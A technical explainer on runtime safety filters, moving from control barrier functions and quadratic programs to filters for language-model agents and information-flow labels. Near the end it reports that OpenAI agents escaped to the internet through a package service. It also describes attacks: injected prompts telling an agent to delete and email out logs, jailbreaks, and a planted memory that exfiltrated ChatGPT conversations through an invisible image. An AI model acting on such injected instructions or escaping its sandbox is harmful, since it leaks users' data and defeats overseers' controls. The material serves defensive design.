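If δ has no upper limit, this barrier condition can no longer make the program infeasible, but the barrier guarantee no longer holds when δ is above zero. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the penalty ρ to adjust the balance between performance and safety, and the slack δ as a warning signal for a supervising program.

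*V-OCBF* (2025), which learns barriers from recorded data, uses the same squared penalty and describes it as relaxing the safety constraint only when strictly necessary. In its experiments δ stayed close to zero. But a squared penalty is almost zero for a very small violation, so the program uses some slack whenever the proposal breaks the constraint, even if a fully compliant action exists. Suppose the assistant proposes a single payment of 3,000 against the limit of 2,000. With ρ = 9 the program's solution is to pay 2,100, and with ρ = 99 it is 2,010. Both payments exceed only the gradual limit, and the day's total stays under the cap. With γ = 1 the limit is the cap itself, so the filter would allow a payment that exceeds the cap. A safer design first solves the program without slack and adds slack only if that fails.

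Slack does not weaken the safety guarantee if it relaxes only constraints other than safety. In the cruise control example by Ames and colleagues, the program can miss the driver's chosen speed, with a penalty, but must keep the required distance to the car ahead.

If two safety rules conflict, the designer can rank them. Lee, Kim and Ames (2023), in *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*, keep the most important constraint strict and give slack to the others in order of priority. They tested this on a four-legged robot that had to reach its goal through areas with different levels of danger. The method guarantees only the top constraint, and only if that constraint can be satisfied by itself. The robot's behaviour also depended so much on the weights in the program that Lee and colleagues added a sampling method to choose them.

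Another option is to switch to a fallback action. This preserves the guarantee if the designer built the barrier from a backup policy, as the braking-distance function is built from full braking. The fallback also helps when a solution exists but the solver doesn't find it in time.

Refusing the action is the simplest response, and it usually works for the firm because making no payment can't raise the total. But refusing a new action doesn't stop a robot that is already rolling towards a wall. It also can't settle the conflict over the tax instalment, where paying breaks one of the owner's rules and not paying breaks the other, so only the owner can decide. For checks on physical machines, Or therefore lists five outcomes: authorise the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback, or escalate the decision.

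### Checking the solver's answer

A numerical solver stops when its answer is within a set tolerance, so the action it returns can slightly violate a safety constraint. *OSQP* (2017), which introduces a widely used solver for quadratic programs, gives a stopping rule that accepts a violation of up to an absolute tolerance plus a relative tolerance multiplied by the largest quantity in the constraints. If both tolerances are 0.001 and payments are limited to a total of 2,000, the solver may return payments totalling 2,002 and report success. If the same program also handles a transfer of 200,000 between the firm's own accounts, the permitted error rises to about 200 for every constraint, including the payment limit.

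A solver can also return an action that satisfies the constraints but is far from the nearest safe one. *Operator splitting for a homogeneous embedding of the linear complementarity problem* (2020), which presents a rival solver called SCS, gives an example. OSQP returned an almost feasible answer with a duality gap, a bound on how far the answer is from optimal, of about 1,300, when the target was around 0.01. This kind of error makes the filter change the action more than necessary, but doesn't make the action unsafe. Mestres and colleagues name numerical error as a safety risk, and add that putting a solver into an aircraft's control loop means certifying it for every flight scenario.

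After the solver finishes, a separate check that takes little compute can catch answers that break a constraint. It rounds the action to the form it will execute in, for example whole cents, multiplies it by A and compares each row with b. If any row fails, the action is blocked. To keep harmless rounding errors from causing refusals, the designer can give the solver a limit of 1,995 and test its answer against 2,000. The check is a few lines of code, so a person can review all of it, which is hardly possible for a solver.

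Numerail, a system for AI agents that its developer calls a working prototype, uses this separation. A domain expert writes the policy as numerical bounds, and one component looks for the smallest correction that brings the agent's proposal inside them. A second component then tests the result against every constraint, without assuming that the first component got it right. If the test fails for any reason, nothing executes. This makes errors in the search harmless, but an error in the bounds would pass both components because both use the same A and b.

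The second test also doesn't check whether the action is the nearest safe one. Goel's procedure could check this, since it tests the multipliers as well.

### What the distance measures

The "nearest safe action" is the safe action u that minimizes (u − û)ᵀW(u − û). It can be quite different from the action the agent would have chosen had it known the rules, although the name suggests they are the same.

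The correction from (2,000, 1,000) to (1,500, 500) settles neither invoice. The firm may owe late fees to both suppliers, and if the courier accepts only full payment, the 500 payment achieves nothing. Paying the supplier in full and leaving the courier for later, (2,000, 0), would have settled one invoice. But that action is 1,000 away from the proposal, while the pair of part-payments is 707 away, so the program with equal weights selects the part-payments.

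The same arithmetic can have worse results in a laboratory. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety architecture for laboratories run by AI, applies a CBF-QP to the AI's commands and describes the smallest correction as preserving scientific intent. Suppose a reaction needs two liquids in a ratio of 2 to 1, the AI proposes 20 and 10 millilitres, and the vessel has room for only 20. With equal weights, the filter adds 15 and 5 millilitres, a ratio of 3 to 1. The vessel doesn't overflow, but the experiment has changed, and for some reactions an excess of one ingredient is itself a hazard. A chemist would have scaled both amounts down to about 13.3 and 6.7. To get that answer from the program, the designer has to know that the ratio matters and either use weights of 1 and 2 or add the ratio as a constraint.

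Units affect the answer too. If the software records the supplier's payment in whole units of currency and the courier's in cents, the proposal becomes (2,000, 100,000) and the constraint becomes u₁ + 0.01u₂ ≤ 2,000. With equal weights, the filter now pays the supplier 1,000.10 and the courier 999.90. The supplier takes nearly the whole cut, although the proposal and the limit are the same as before, because changing the courier's payment by one unit of currency now counts as a change of 100, which becomes 10,000 when squared. The problem is harder to avoid for a robot, whose command may combine a forward speed in metres per second with a turning speed in degrees per second, because there is no natural way to convert one into the other.

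Choosing the weights is therefore a judgement about what matters, even if they are all equal. As Or puts it, the replacement is the closest action "under the chosen norm". Designers sometimes choose the norm for other reasons. Mousavi and colleagues use a weighting that makes the solution easy to compute, because the filter then only has to cut off commands at their limits. This is reasonable for an aircraft's controls if the resulting corrections are acceptable, but being easy to compute doesn't show that they are. For some parts of an action, such as the choice of recipient, there is no useful measure of distance between the options.

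### Corrections that stall the task

Even if the filter chooses the nearest safe action at every moment, the agent may still never reach its goal. Suppose a warehouse robot has to reach a pallet on the other side of a long shelf, and its controller always proposes driving straight at the pallet. When the robot reaches the shelf, the filter removes the part of the motion that points into the shelf and keeps the part that runs along it. The robot moves along the shelf until it is directly opposite the pallet. There the whole proposed motion points into the shelf, so the nearest safe action is to stand still. If someone pushes the robot slightly to one side, it moves back to the same spot.

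In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020), Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada prove that such resting points can arise even in a linear system with a single convex obstacle, and derive the conditions under which they attract the system. They combine the barrier with a function that rewards progress towards a goal, and propose an extended program that avoids resting points on the obstacle's boundary. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) extends the analysis to several obstacles, which may overlap, and to plain safety filters. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives simple conditions on the filter's parameters that lead to well-behaved motion in linear systems with linear safety limits.

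Payments can also stall. Suppose the firm has 4,000 left today, exactly enough to pay one invoice. With γ = 0.5, each payment can cover only half of what remains, so the firm still owes 3.91 after ten payments.

The usual reply to these objections is that forward invariance guarantees safety, not task success. The robot stalled without hitting the shelf, and the payments stayed within the cap even though the invoices were not fully paid. A filter that also had to finish the task would need to understand it, which would make the filter a second agent with the same weaknesses as the first. It is simpler to tell the agent what happened and let it make a new plan. For the two invoices, the tool's result could state that the payments were 1,500 and 500 and that the next step may use up to 1,000. The assistant can then pay the missing 500 on each invoice, which uses exactly the 1,000 allowed. If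 the robot's planner is told that the shelf blocks the way, it can first send the robot to the end of the shelf.

This reply is convincing for stalled tasks if the agent gets the message. An assistant that sees only "payment successful" will record both invoices as settled. The reply is weaker when the corrected action itself causes harm, as the wrong mixture in the laboratory might. That action counted as safe because no constraint covered the ratio, and it is too late to replan once the liquids are in the vessel.

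When an action makes sense only as a whole, the designer can forbid partial versions of it, so that each invoice has two permitted amounts, zero and the full sum. The set of allowed actions is then no longer convex, but two invoices give only four combinations and ten give 1,024, which a computer can check almost instantly. Given the invoices for 2,000 and 1,000 and the limit of 2,000, this filter pays the paper supplier in full and leaves the courier for later. It could also refuse both payments, report the limit and let the assistant choose, since a payment can wait a few seconds. For a moving robot, a nearby safe correction is more useful than a refusal because there is often no time to wait for another choice.

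## Safety filters built for language-model agents

A safety filter needs a state it can measure and a model of how each action changes that state. For a robot arm, engineers usually have both, because sensors report the arm's position and its motion follows known equations. For an agent that edits files, the designer first has to decide what counts as the state. The filters built for language-model agents differ mainly in where they get their state and model. They resemble a CBF-QP less as the agent's work gets further from moving a machine.

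### A laboratory that rejects a plan

*Safe-SDL*, the proposed architecture for AI-run laboratories, follows the classical theory most closely. A language model plans the experiments. Below it, a program called the safety kernel tests each plan in a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with sensor readings from the real laboratory. At the lowest level, next to the instruments, a CBF-QP on dedicated hardware corrects individual commands.

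In the paper's main example, the planner issues a command to add all of a catalyst to a reactor at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300°C, more than the cooling system can handle, so the barrier function h becomes negative along the simulated path. The safety kernel rejects the command and recommends adding the catalyst more slowly. The planner then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, which the kernel accepts. Having the planner choose the replacement, instead of a quadratic program, avoids the "nearest" mixture that meets the safety constraint but ruins the experiment.

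*Safe-SDL* reports no test of the architecture. It calls the catalyst case a documented intervention but gives no measurements from it. It defines measures such as the false-alarm rate but reports no values for them, and it leaves deployment results to later versions. The benchmarks it cites, on which language models often miss laboratory hazards, show only that some check is necessary.

### A robot arm that has to find its obstacle

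A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" and outputs the motions of a robot arm. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a system called AEGIS that filters such a model's output through a CBF-QP, and measured the effect. The system model is very simple, since the gripper's speed is 0.2 times the command. The hard part is constructing the barrier function h, because the filter is not given the obstacles' positions.

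AEGIS locates obstacles from images. A vision-language model takes the instruction and an image of the scene and identifies the one object most likely to be in the way, for example a red milk carton. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth readings from two viewpoints turn it into a cloud of points in space. The software discards the farthest 20% of the points as probable errors, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and the barrier function h is the distance between the two ellipsoids.

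The filter then changes the proposed motion as little as possible, subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h. The controller runs 20 times a second, so a command held for one step can use up about half the remaining distance, which corresponds to γ = 0.5 in the discrete form. With only one constraint, the correction takes 0.356 milliseconds, about 1/47 of the time the robot's model takes to generate the motion.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated episodes, with everyday objects placed near the target or in the arm's path. They ran every episode twice, once with a gripper that could move but not rotate and once with a gripper that could do both.

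| | Moving only: model alone | Moving only: with AEGIS | Moving and rotating: model alone | Moving and rotating: with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision | 18.7% | 77.9% | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed | 50.9% | 68.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Besides improving safety, the filter increased task success, because an arm that knocks things over often hides or moves the object it is supposed to pick up. Success fell only on the long tasks with a rotating gripper, from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observe that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training, such as unusual heights, where the model may behave erratically.

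The paper proves that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the ellipsoids enclose both, yet between a fifth and a third of the episodes still ended in collisions. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, the detector misplaced the object, or the software discarded some of the object's points. The quadratic program then kept the gripper away from an ellipsoid that wasn't where the obstacle was. The filter also doesn't cover the rest of the arm, which sometimes hit things. Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real arm with two tasks, but present those results as a video, without success rates.

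Later work applies the barrier at different points. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) extends the discrete condition from the next action to a whole sequence of planned actions. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the quadratic program only for training. The robot acts without a filter while the system records what the program would have changed, and the model then trains on those records. The trained robot also runs without a filter. Omitting the filter avoids pushing the arm into unfamiliar positions, but without runtime enforcement, nothing stops a bad action that training failed to prevent.

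Some safety rules can't be expressed as a distance to an ellipsoid. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) places AEGIS in a fast control loop and RoboGuard in a slower one. RoboGuard uses a language model to translate safety rules from ordinary language into formal logic.

### A drone that takes orders in words

A quadratic program that corrects velocities can't correct a command like "emergency evasion", because the command doesn't specify an exact motion. *SAGE-LLM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks such commands in a system where a language model directs a drone chasing another drone. It represents each command as a cone, defined by an intended direction and the angle by which the drone may deviate from it. Precise tracking might get an angle of 10 degrees and emergency evasion 60. The check predicts where the drone would end up for the directions in the cone, finds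 the smallest distance to any obstacle and subtracts a safety margin. If the result isn't negative, every direction in the cone is safe.

Suppose the next move is 10 metres long, and a round obstacle with a radius of 2 metres has its centre 10 metres away, 30 degrees to the side. With a 10-degree cone, the drone could end up as close as 3.5 metres to the obstacle's centre, which is 1.5 metres from its surface, so the command passes if the required safety margin is 1 metre. A vaguer command has a wider cone and needs more free space to pass. A 60-degree cone, for example, includes the direction straight into the obstacle, so the command fails.

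If a command passes, a controller trained by reinforcement learning flies the drone. If it fails, a language model takes over and plans the avoidance manoeuvre, instead of the drone falling back on a fixed action like full braking.

In a simulation with five obstacles, the system completed 90% of its missions, and 92% of its episodes had no safety violation. A reinforcement-learning controller without safety constraints completed 92% of its missions, but only 52% of its episodes were free of violations. Zhao and colleagues also report that 99.73% of the system's steps were safe. The per-episode figure is more informative because an episode has many steps and one collision can destroy the drone.

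With the obstacles in random positions, removing the check reduced the share of episodes without a violation from 85% to 45%. This is good evidence that the check matters, although the figures are rough. All the whole-episode percentages in this comparison are multiples of 5, so there may have been as few as 20 episodes per setting.

Zhao and colleagues describe the check as provable safety certification. Their proof applies to control laws that satisfy a barrier condition in each of several basic directions. In the experiments, a learned controller flies the drone, and the proof doesn't show that this controller follows such a law. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the violations in the other 8% of episodes.

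### When the state is a page of text

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that control theory still applies when a shopping agent sees a web page or a driving agent may get only a written description of the road, because harm results from a sequence of actions and their consequences. They criticise existing guardrails for judging what the agent writes instead of what happens next, and for only refusing when something looks wrong, since a refusal doesn't stop a moving car.

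Their filter, ReGuard, starts from a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far the true state s is from failure. For the car, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For the shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart total. The filter sees only text, so a small language model converts the recent observations and actions into a list of numbers, the latent state z. The safety value function assigns each latent state the best margin that the agent can still guarantee:

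$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

The minimum finds the tightest moment of a run, and the maximum is over all policies π, which are the possible ways of acting from now on. If V(z) is negative, failure is unavoidable whatever the agent does. To judge a proposed action a, the filter needs its value one step ahead, where s′ and z′ are the states after the action and E is the average over what may happen:

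$$Q(z,a) = \min\{\,\ell(s'),\ \mathbb{E}[V(z')]\,\}$$

In the example with the firm's debit due at five o'clock, V at noon is 500, the margin left if the assistant pays nothing more. A payment of 1,000 has a Q of −500, so the filter intervenes. V is computed over every possible policy and the backup-policy method uses only one, but both give 500 here because paying nothing is the best policy.

Pandya and colleagues name control barrier functions as one way to build a safety filter, but ReGuard doesn't use one. It passes any action with a positive Q, without limiting how fast the margin may shrink. Otherwise, a recovery policy takes over and aims for the action with the highest Q, rather than the safe action closest to the proposal. If V were exact and every outcome certain, the best action would never reduce V, so V would still satisfy the discrete barrier condition for any γ. But ReGuard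 has only a learned estimate of V, and the paper gives no bound on its error.

The estimate comes from reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the true state is available and the margin can be computed after every step. Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model this way. They acknowledge that many kinds of agent have no simulator with reliable safety outcomes.

In the driving test, the agent steers a simulated car through obstacles by answering a multiple-choice question at each step. When ReGuard's recovery policy did all the driving, the car reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. The same kind of filter with access to the true coordinates succeeded in 85.2%, so working from text lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job without training, succeeded in 31.7%. ReGuard was overconfident about safety and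 flagged only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy could not save the car.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter for three Llama models that it hadn't been trained to imitate, and each of them drove best with it. They compared it with a classifier trained to predict whether the next step would cause a crash. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it predicted a crash, which isn't possible on a real road. One recovery policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone, but adding such a policy to the classifier barely helped, because there was usually no safe manoeuvre left by the time a crash was one step away.

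The shopping test is much weaker evidence. The agent had to bring a cart under 50 dollars and could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of only eight starting carts (87.5%), and the untrained version of the same small model succeeded with five (62.5%). GPT-4o did as well as ReGuard without this training. A short program that removes the five most expensive items would solve the task exactly. A learned value function is more useful when nobody can write down how actions affect the margin.

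### An agent that calls software tools

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) object that barrier functions and predictive safety filters start from a dynamical model, and that tool-using agents don't come with one. For example, no equation gives the effect of a "delete" command. These agents do have logs, which record what they did in each situation and what happened next.

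The first step is to reduce the agent's long transcript to a few predicates, or true-or-false conditions. In Baheri and Wei's file-system test, the predicates record whether the agent is in the protected directory, can write files, has confirmation for the change, and has already made a destructive call. Each combination of true and false values is one state, so four predicates give at most 16 states. The actions are types of tool call, such as "read", "write" and "delete". If a call's argument matters for safety, the designer has to include it in the action type or add a predicate for it.

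The agent's work then becomes a finite controlled Markov chain, a system that moves between a limited number of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Some states are unsafe, such as those in which the agent has deleted something irreplaceable, and the system never leaves them once it enters. The action HALT hands control to a person and ends the task safely. It is always allowed, so the agent never runs out of safe actions. The filter is a table that lists the actions allowed in each state.

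Nobody knows the true probabilities, so they have to come from the logs. Suppose that in 1,000 logged payments to confirmed suppliers, the money always reached the right account. The obvious estimate for the risk of a wrong payment is zero, but 1,000 successes don't prove that. Baheri and Wei therefore surround each estimate with a confidence set, which contains every probability distribution within a certain distance β of it:

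$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

Here n is the number of observations used, k is the number of possible outcomes, and R is the number of state-action pairs with more than one possible outcome. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the confidence sets contain the true probabilities. The distance sums the differences in probability over all outcomes, so moving one percentage point from a good outcome to a bad one counts as two. With n = 1,000, k = 2, R = 10 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.11, and the risk of a wrong payment could be as high as 5.5%.

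The designer must choose n before seeing the logs, and the method uses exactly the first n observations of each pair. Otherwise, the amount of data could depend on how earlier actions turned out, which would bias the estimate. If the logs contain fewer than n observations of a pair, the method assumes nothing about that pair's probabilities.

The last step, robust value iteration, calculates the highest risk that is compatible with the logs. Let V̄ₖ(s) be the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state within k more actions. It is always 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. With no actions left, it is 0 in every other state. For longer runs, the calculation works backwards:

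$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\ \max_{q \in C(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s')$$

D(s) is the set of permitted actions, and C(s,a) is the confidence set for the outcomes of action a. The formula assumes that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted action and that the outcome probabilities are the worst in the confidence set. In the payment example, the worst-case risk is 5.5% for one payment, 10.6% for two and 15.5% for three. With 100,000 logged payments instead of 1,000, the risk for three payments would be at most 1.6%. The method needs a lot of data partly because it uses a loose bound. An exact bound for an action with two outcomes would give about 0.5% for one payment from the original 1,000 records, instead of 5.5%.

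If the calculation gives a risk higher than the designer will accept, the method removes permitted actions one at a time until the risk is low enough. It starts with those whose removal reduces risk most and affects the task least. In the worst case, the final filter permits only HALT, which is safe but useless. The guarantee doesn't depend on which language model runs behind the filter, because the calculation assumes the worst possible one. The owner can therefore replace the model without repeating the calculation.

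Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. They built filters from 100 separate sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the calculated limit. With the larger logs, the limit averaged 7.4%, while the true worst-case risk averaged 0.8%. In a single run with logs of the larger size, the filter was so conservative that it forbade about half of all state-action pairs.

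The file-system test used 4,000 logged episodes of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A filter that treated the estimated probabilities as exact calculated a risk of zero, because the logs contained no harmful outcomes. An adversarial agent running under this filter then caused harm in every trial. The robust filter blocked the dangerous actions because it had no data on them. It forbade 4.2% of the state-action pairs, compared with 80.2% for a simple rule against rarely seen actions.

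Baheri and Wei then ran seven controllers behind the same filter: the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models, each at two settings of randomness. Each controller ran 150 episodes, 39 of which contained a prompt injection that told the agent to delete the production logs and email them out. When the filter blocked a call, the model could try again, and the fourth refusal in a row triggered HALT. None of the 1,050 episodes ended unsafely. Without the filter, the controllers' unsafe rates ranged from zero to 84.7%. The paper gives detailed results for five of the seven:

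| Controller | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no randomness | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no randomness | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no randomness | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with randomness | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

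The 3B model tended to change file permissions before asking for confirmation. It improved because, when the filter blocked that call, it went back for the confirmation and could then finish the task. The 1.5B model kept trying the same forbidden call until the filter halted it. With no randomness, the 7B model behaved unsafely only when attacked, and the filter blocked its 39 injected "delete" calls without affecting its success rate.

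With zero failures in 150 episodes, each controller's true failure rate could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence, and the average over all seven could be as high as 0.29%. The models are also small and old, but this matters less than usual because the guarantee covers any agent that stays within the listed actions and outcomes. A more capable agent could, however, find an outcome that the designer didn't list, which neither the proof nor this experiment covers. OpenAI's agents did this when they used a package service to reach the internet.

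### Who supplies the model

Baheri and Wei's objection to barrier functions applies to methods that need equations for how the state changes. It doesn't rule out control theory in general, which is the whole basis for ReGuard, the method from Pandya and colleagues. Both methods treat safety as a sequence of decisions and calculate the value of a state by working backwards from its possible futures. Baheri and Wei also use a model of how the state changes, which they estimate from logs because nobody can write it down in advance, while ReGuard learns from a simulator.

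The objection doesn't apply to every tool either. The system model for payments is subtraction, so there is no point in estimating their effect on the day's total from thousands of logs. Logs help predict outcomes that can't be calculated, such as whether a supplier will confirm its bank details.

When neither equations nor a simulator is available, the case for Baheri and Wei's method is stronger because it gives an upper bound on the risk, based on the available data. ReGuard gives no such bound, but it can handle much richer situations than a few true-or-false predicates can describe. The choice depends largely on whether such predicates can capture everything that matters.

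### The price of leaving something out

The guarantee assumes that the predicates contain everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. Suppose one predicate records that the owner has confirmed a supplier's bank details, but not when. The filter then treats a confirmation from this morning and one from a year ago as the same state. But the probability that a payment goes to the wrong account is 0.2% in the first case and 0.7% in the second, because the supplier may have changed banks during the year.

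Baheri and Wei measure such differences with a number η, the largest distance between the outcome probabilities of two histories that look the same to the filter. In this example, the probability of a wrong payment differs by 0.005, and so does the probability of a correct one, so η is 0.01. An overlooked difference of this size can add at most η/2 to the risk at each step. Over a task of T steps, it adds at most

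$$\frac{T\eta}{2}$$

With T = 20 and η = 0.01, the added risk is 0.1. A filter with a calculated risk limit of 2% could therefore guarantee only a 12% limit, even though the difference at each step is half a percentage point. Keeping the added risk below 1% in a 20-step task would require η below 0.001. The formula also assumes that the designer's list of possible outcomes is complete, so it doesn't cover outcomes missing from that list.

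The real added risk may be far smaller, since the formula assumes that every step is affected as badly as possible. But it is hard to show from logs that η is small. Baheri and Wei checked whether the outcomes in their file-system test depended on the previous state, and found no significant sign of it. The largest difference they measured was 0.08, well within what chance alone would produce, so the data were consistent with a perfect set of predicates. But the data could not rule out a poor set, since an η of 0.08 would mean an added risk of up to 0.4 for a ten-step task.

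The check can detect serious omissions. When Baheri and Wei deleted the predicate for confirmation, four of the seven state-action pairs with enough data failed the test. They conclude that the check "can refute a predicate set, never certify one". Adding predicates as a precaution has a drawback, because each new one can double the number of states. Ten predicates allow 1,024 states, so the same logs provide far fewer observations of each.

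### Filters on the text itself

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies a barrier function inside the language model while it generates text. It treats the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token, as the state of the system. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the hidden states of harmful answers from those of harmless ones, and uses the classifier's score as h. If the score becomes negative during generation, a quadratic program finds the smallest change to the hidden state that meets the barrier condition. The earlier work it builds on derived the barrier from a classifier applied to the text, and had to solve a slower optimisation problem during generation.

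Tran and colleagues report that their method substantially reduced the success of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers) across four model families and ten kinds of attack. It was also 58 to 79 times faster than the most similar existing method. They state that the guarantee holds only if the learned barrier captures what is actually harmful. This is uncertain because people or programs label whole answers in the training data, so every token of a harmful answer counts as harmful, even in an innocent opening sentence.

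This is a sensible place to filter harmful text, such as instructions for making a weapon, because the text itself is harmful. But the text of an agent's action doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the action is safe. The same tool call, "pay the paper supplier 1,800", is acceptable when the firm has spent 7,000 today but breaks the spending cap when it has spent 9,000. The model's hidden state might reflect the difference if the current total appears in the conversation, but it can't reflect a debit missing from the conversation.

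The barrier condition also guarantees only that a classifier's score stays above zero, and no equation links that score to the bank balance. A filter on hidden states could still make an agent propose fewer harmful actions, leaving less for the enforcement layer to block. But to limit daily spending, the enforcement layer has to read the ledger and check each payment against it.

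## How information-flow labels decide whether an action is allowed

The enforcement layer can't tell from the day's payment total that a stranger's email prompted a payment of 240. To catch such a payment, it attaches an information-flow label to each piece of data and computes new labels as the agent reads and combines the data. Engineers call this taint tracking.

### Labels and the order between them

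An information-flow label records who may learn the data (confidentiality) and how much trust its source deserves (integrity). In the simplest scheme, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted, which makes four possible labels. The ledger is (trusted, secret) because outsiders can't write to it and mustn't read it. A stranger's email is (untrusted, public).

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, put such labels in an order. Label A may flow to label B, written A ⊑ B, if information labelled A may end up in a place labelled B. Public data may flow into a secret file, but secret data may not flow into a public one. Trusted data may flow into an untrusted place, but untrusted data may not flow into a place that needs trusted data, such as the payee field of a payment. "Secret" and "untrusted" are therefore both high in the order, because each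 restricts where data can go:

$$(\text{trusted, public}) \;\sqsubseteq\; \begin{Bmatrix}(\text{untrusted, public})\\ (\text{trusted, secret})\end{Bmatrix} \;\sqsubseteq\; (\text{untrusted, secret})$$

Data with either of the two middle labels may not flow to a destination with the other, so ledger data may not go into a public email, and a stranger's text may not go into the ledger.

When a program combines data labelled A with data labelled B, the result gets their join, A ⊔ B, the lowest label that both may flow to. Denning argues that the result can't have a lower label than either input, because adding zero to a secret number copies it. She also argues that the result doesn't need a higher label than the join, because if A and B may each flow to some place, a program could copy both there and then combine them. With four labels, the result is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and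 secret if any input is secret. A text based on both the ledger and the stranger's email is therefore (untrusted, secret). An ordered set of labels in which any two have a join is called a lattice, although strictly a lattice also has greatest lower bounds, which agents don't need.

The confidentiality half of this scheme comes from work on military computers. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) precisely defined "security" and "compromise" in a general model of a computer system. In Denning's summary of their rule, a process with clearance P may read data labelled A only if A ⊑ P, and may write to a place labelled B only if P ⊑ B. Data can then pass from A to B only if A ⊑ P ⊑ B, so a process cleared to read secret files can't write to public ones. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) applied the same idea to integrity. Under its best-known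 policy, a process may not read data less trusted than itself or write to data more trusted than itself.

A fixed clearance works poorly for an agent. An invoice assistant cleared for (untrusted, secret) could read everything but could never pay anyone or email an outsider. A more practical design starts the agent at the lowest label and raises the label as the agent reads. Denning describes an early example, Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, which gave each process the join of the labels of everything it had read. Recipients still need fixed labels because, as Denning points out, if a user's label could rise too, anyone could get a top secret clearance by opening a top secret file.

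### Sets of permitted readers

Two levels of confidentiality are too coarse for most offices. The paper supplier may know what the firm owes it, but not what the firm owes the courier. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a richer label, which lists the people who may read the data. The join of two such labels is the intersection of the lists. Suppose the owner and the accountant may read the whole ledger, while the supplier and the courier may each read only their own row. A text based on both rows then gets the label

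$$\{\text{owner, accountant, supplier}\} \sqcup \{\text{owner, accountant, courier}\} = \{\text{owner, accountant}\}$$

A shorter list is a higher label, and data may flow to a channel only if everyone on the channel is on the data's list. The assistant may email the supplier about its unpaid invoices after reading only the supplier's row, but it can no longer send the same email once it has also read the other row.

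Label checks can prevent leaks even when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One from Priya previews the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't yet allowed to see them. After the agent reads both emails, its label is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't answer Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could answer him without approval.

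Integrity labels can also be sets. Costa and colleagues label data with the set of everyone who could have written it. When two pieces of data are combined, the result gets the union of their sets, because anyone who could have changed either source could have affected the result.

### From a tool result to a label on the next action

An agent's context is all the text its model receives: the instructions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned so far. In the procedure that Costa and colleagues give for an ordinary agent loop, the context has the join of the labels of all its parts:

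$$\ell_{\text{context}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n$$

The instructions and the user's request normally start as (trusted, public). Each tool, or a small program wrapped around it, labels the results it returns. For example, Microsoft worked with GitHub to label files from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and files from private ones as private and trusted. The enforcement layer adds each result to the context and raises the context's label to include the result's label.

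When the model replies with a tool call, the choice of tool and its arguments inherit the context's label. The enforcement layer compares that label with the tool's policy, which states what the tool and the recipient permit. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result gets the join of the call's label and the labels of everything the tool may have read, and anything the tool may have written to gets the same label.

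Without labels on stored data, an attacker could get around the check by having the agent save an instruction and read it back later. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. A malicious document or website planted an instruction in the app's "Memories", which keep information about the user between conversations. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in the address of an invisible image. If the planted memory had kept its untrusted label, every conversation that loaded it would have been labeled untrusted too.

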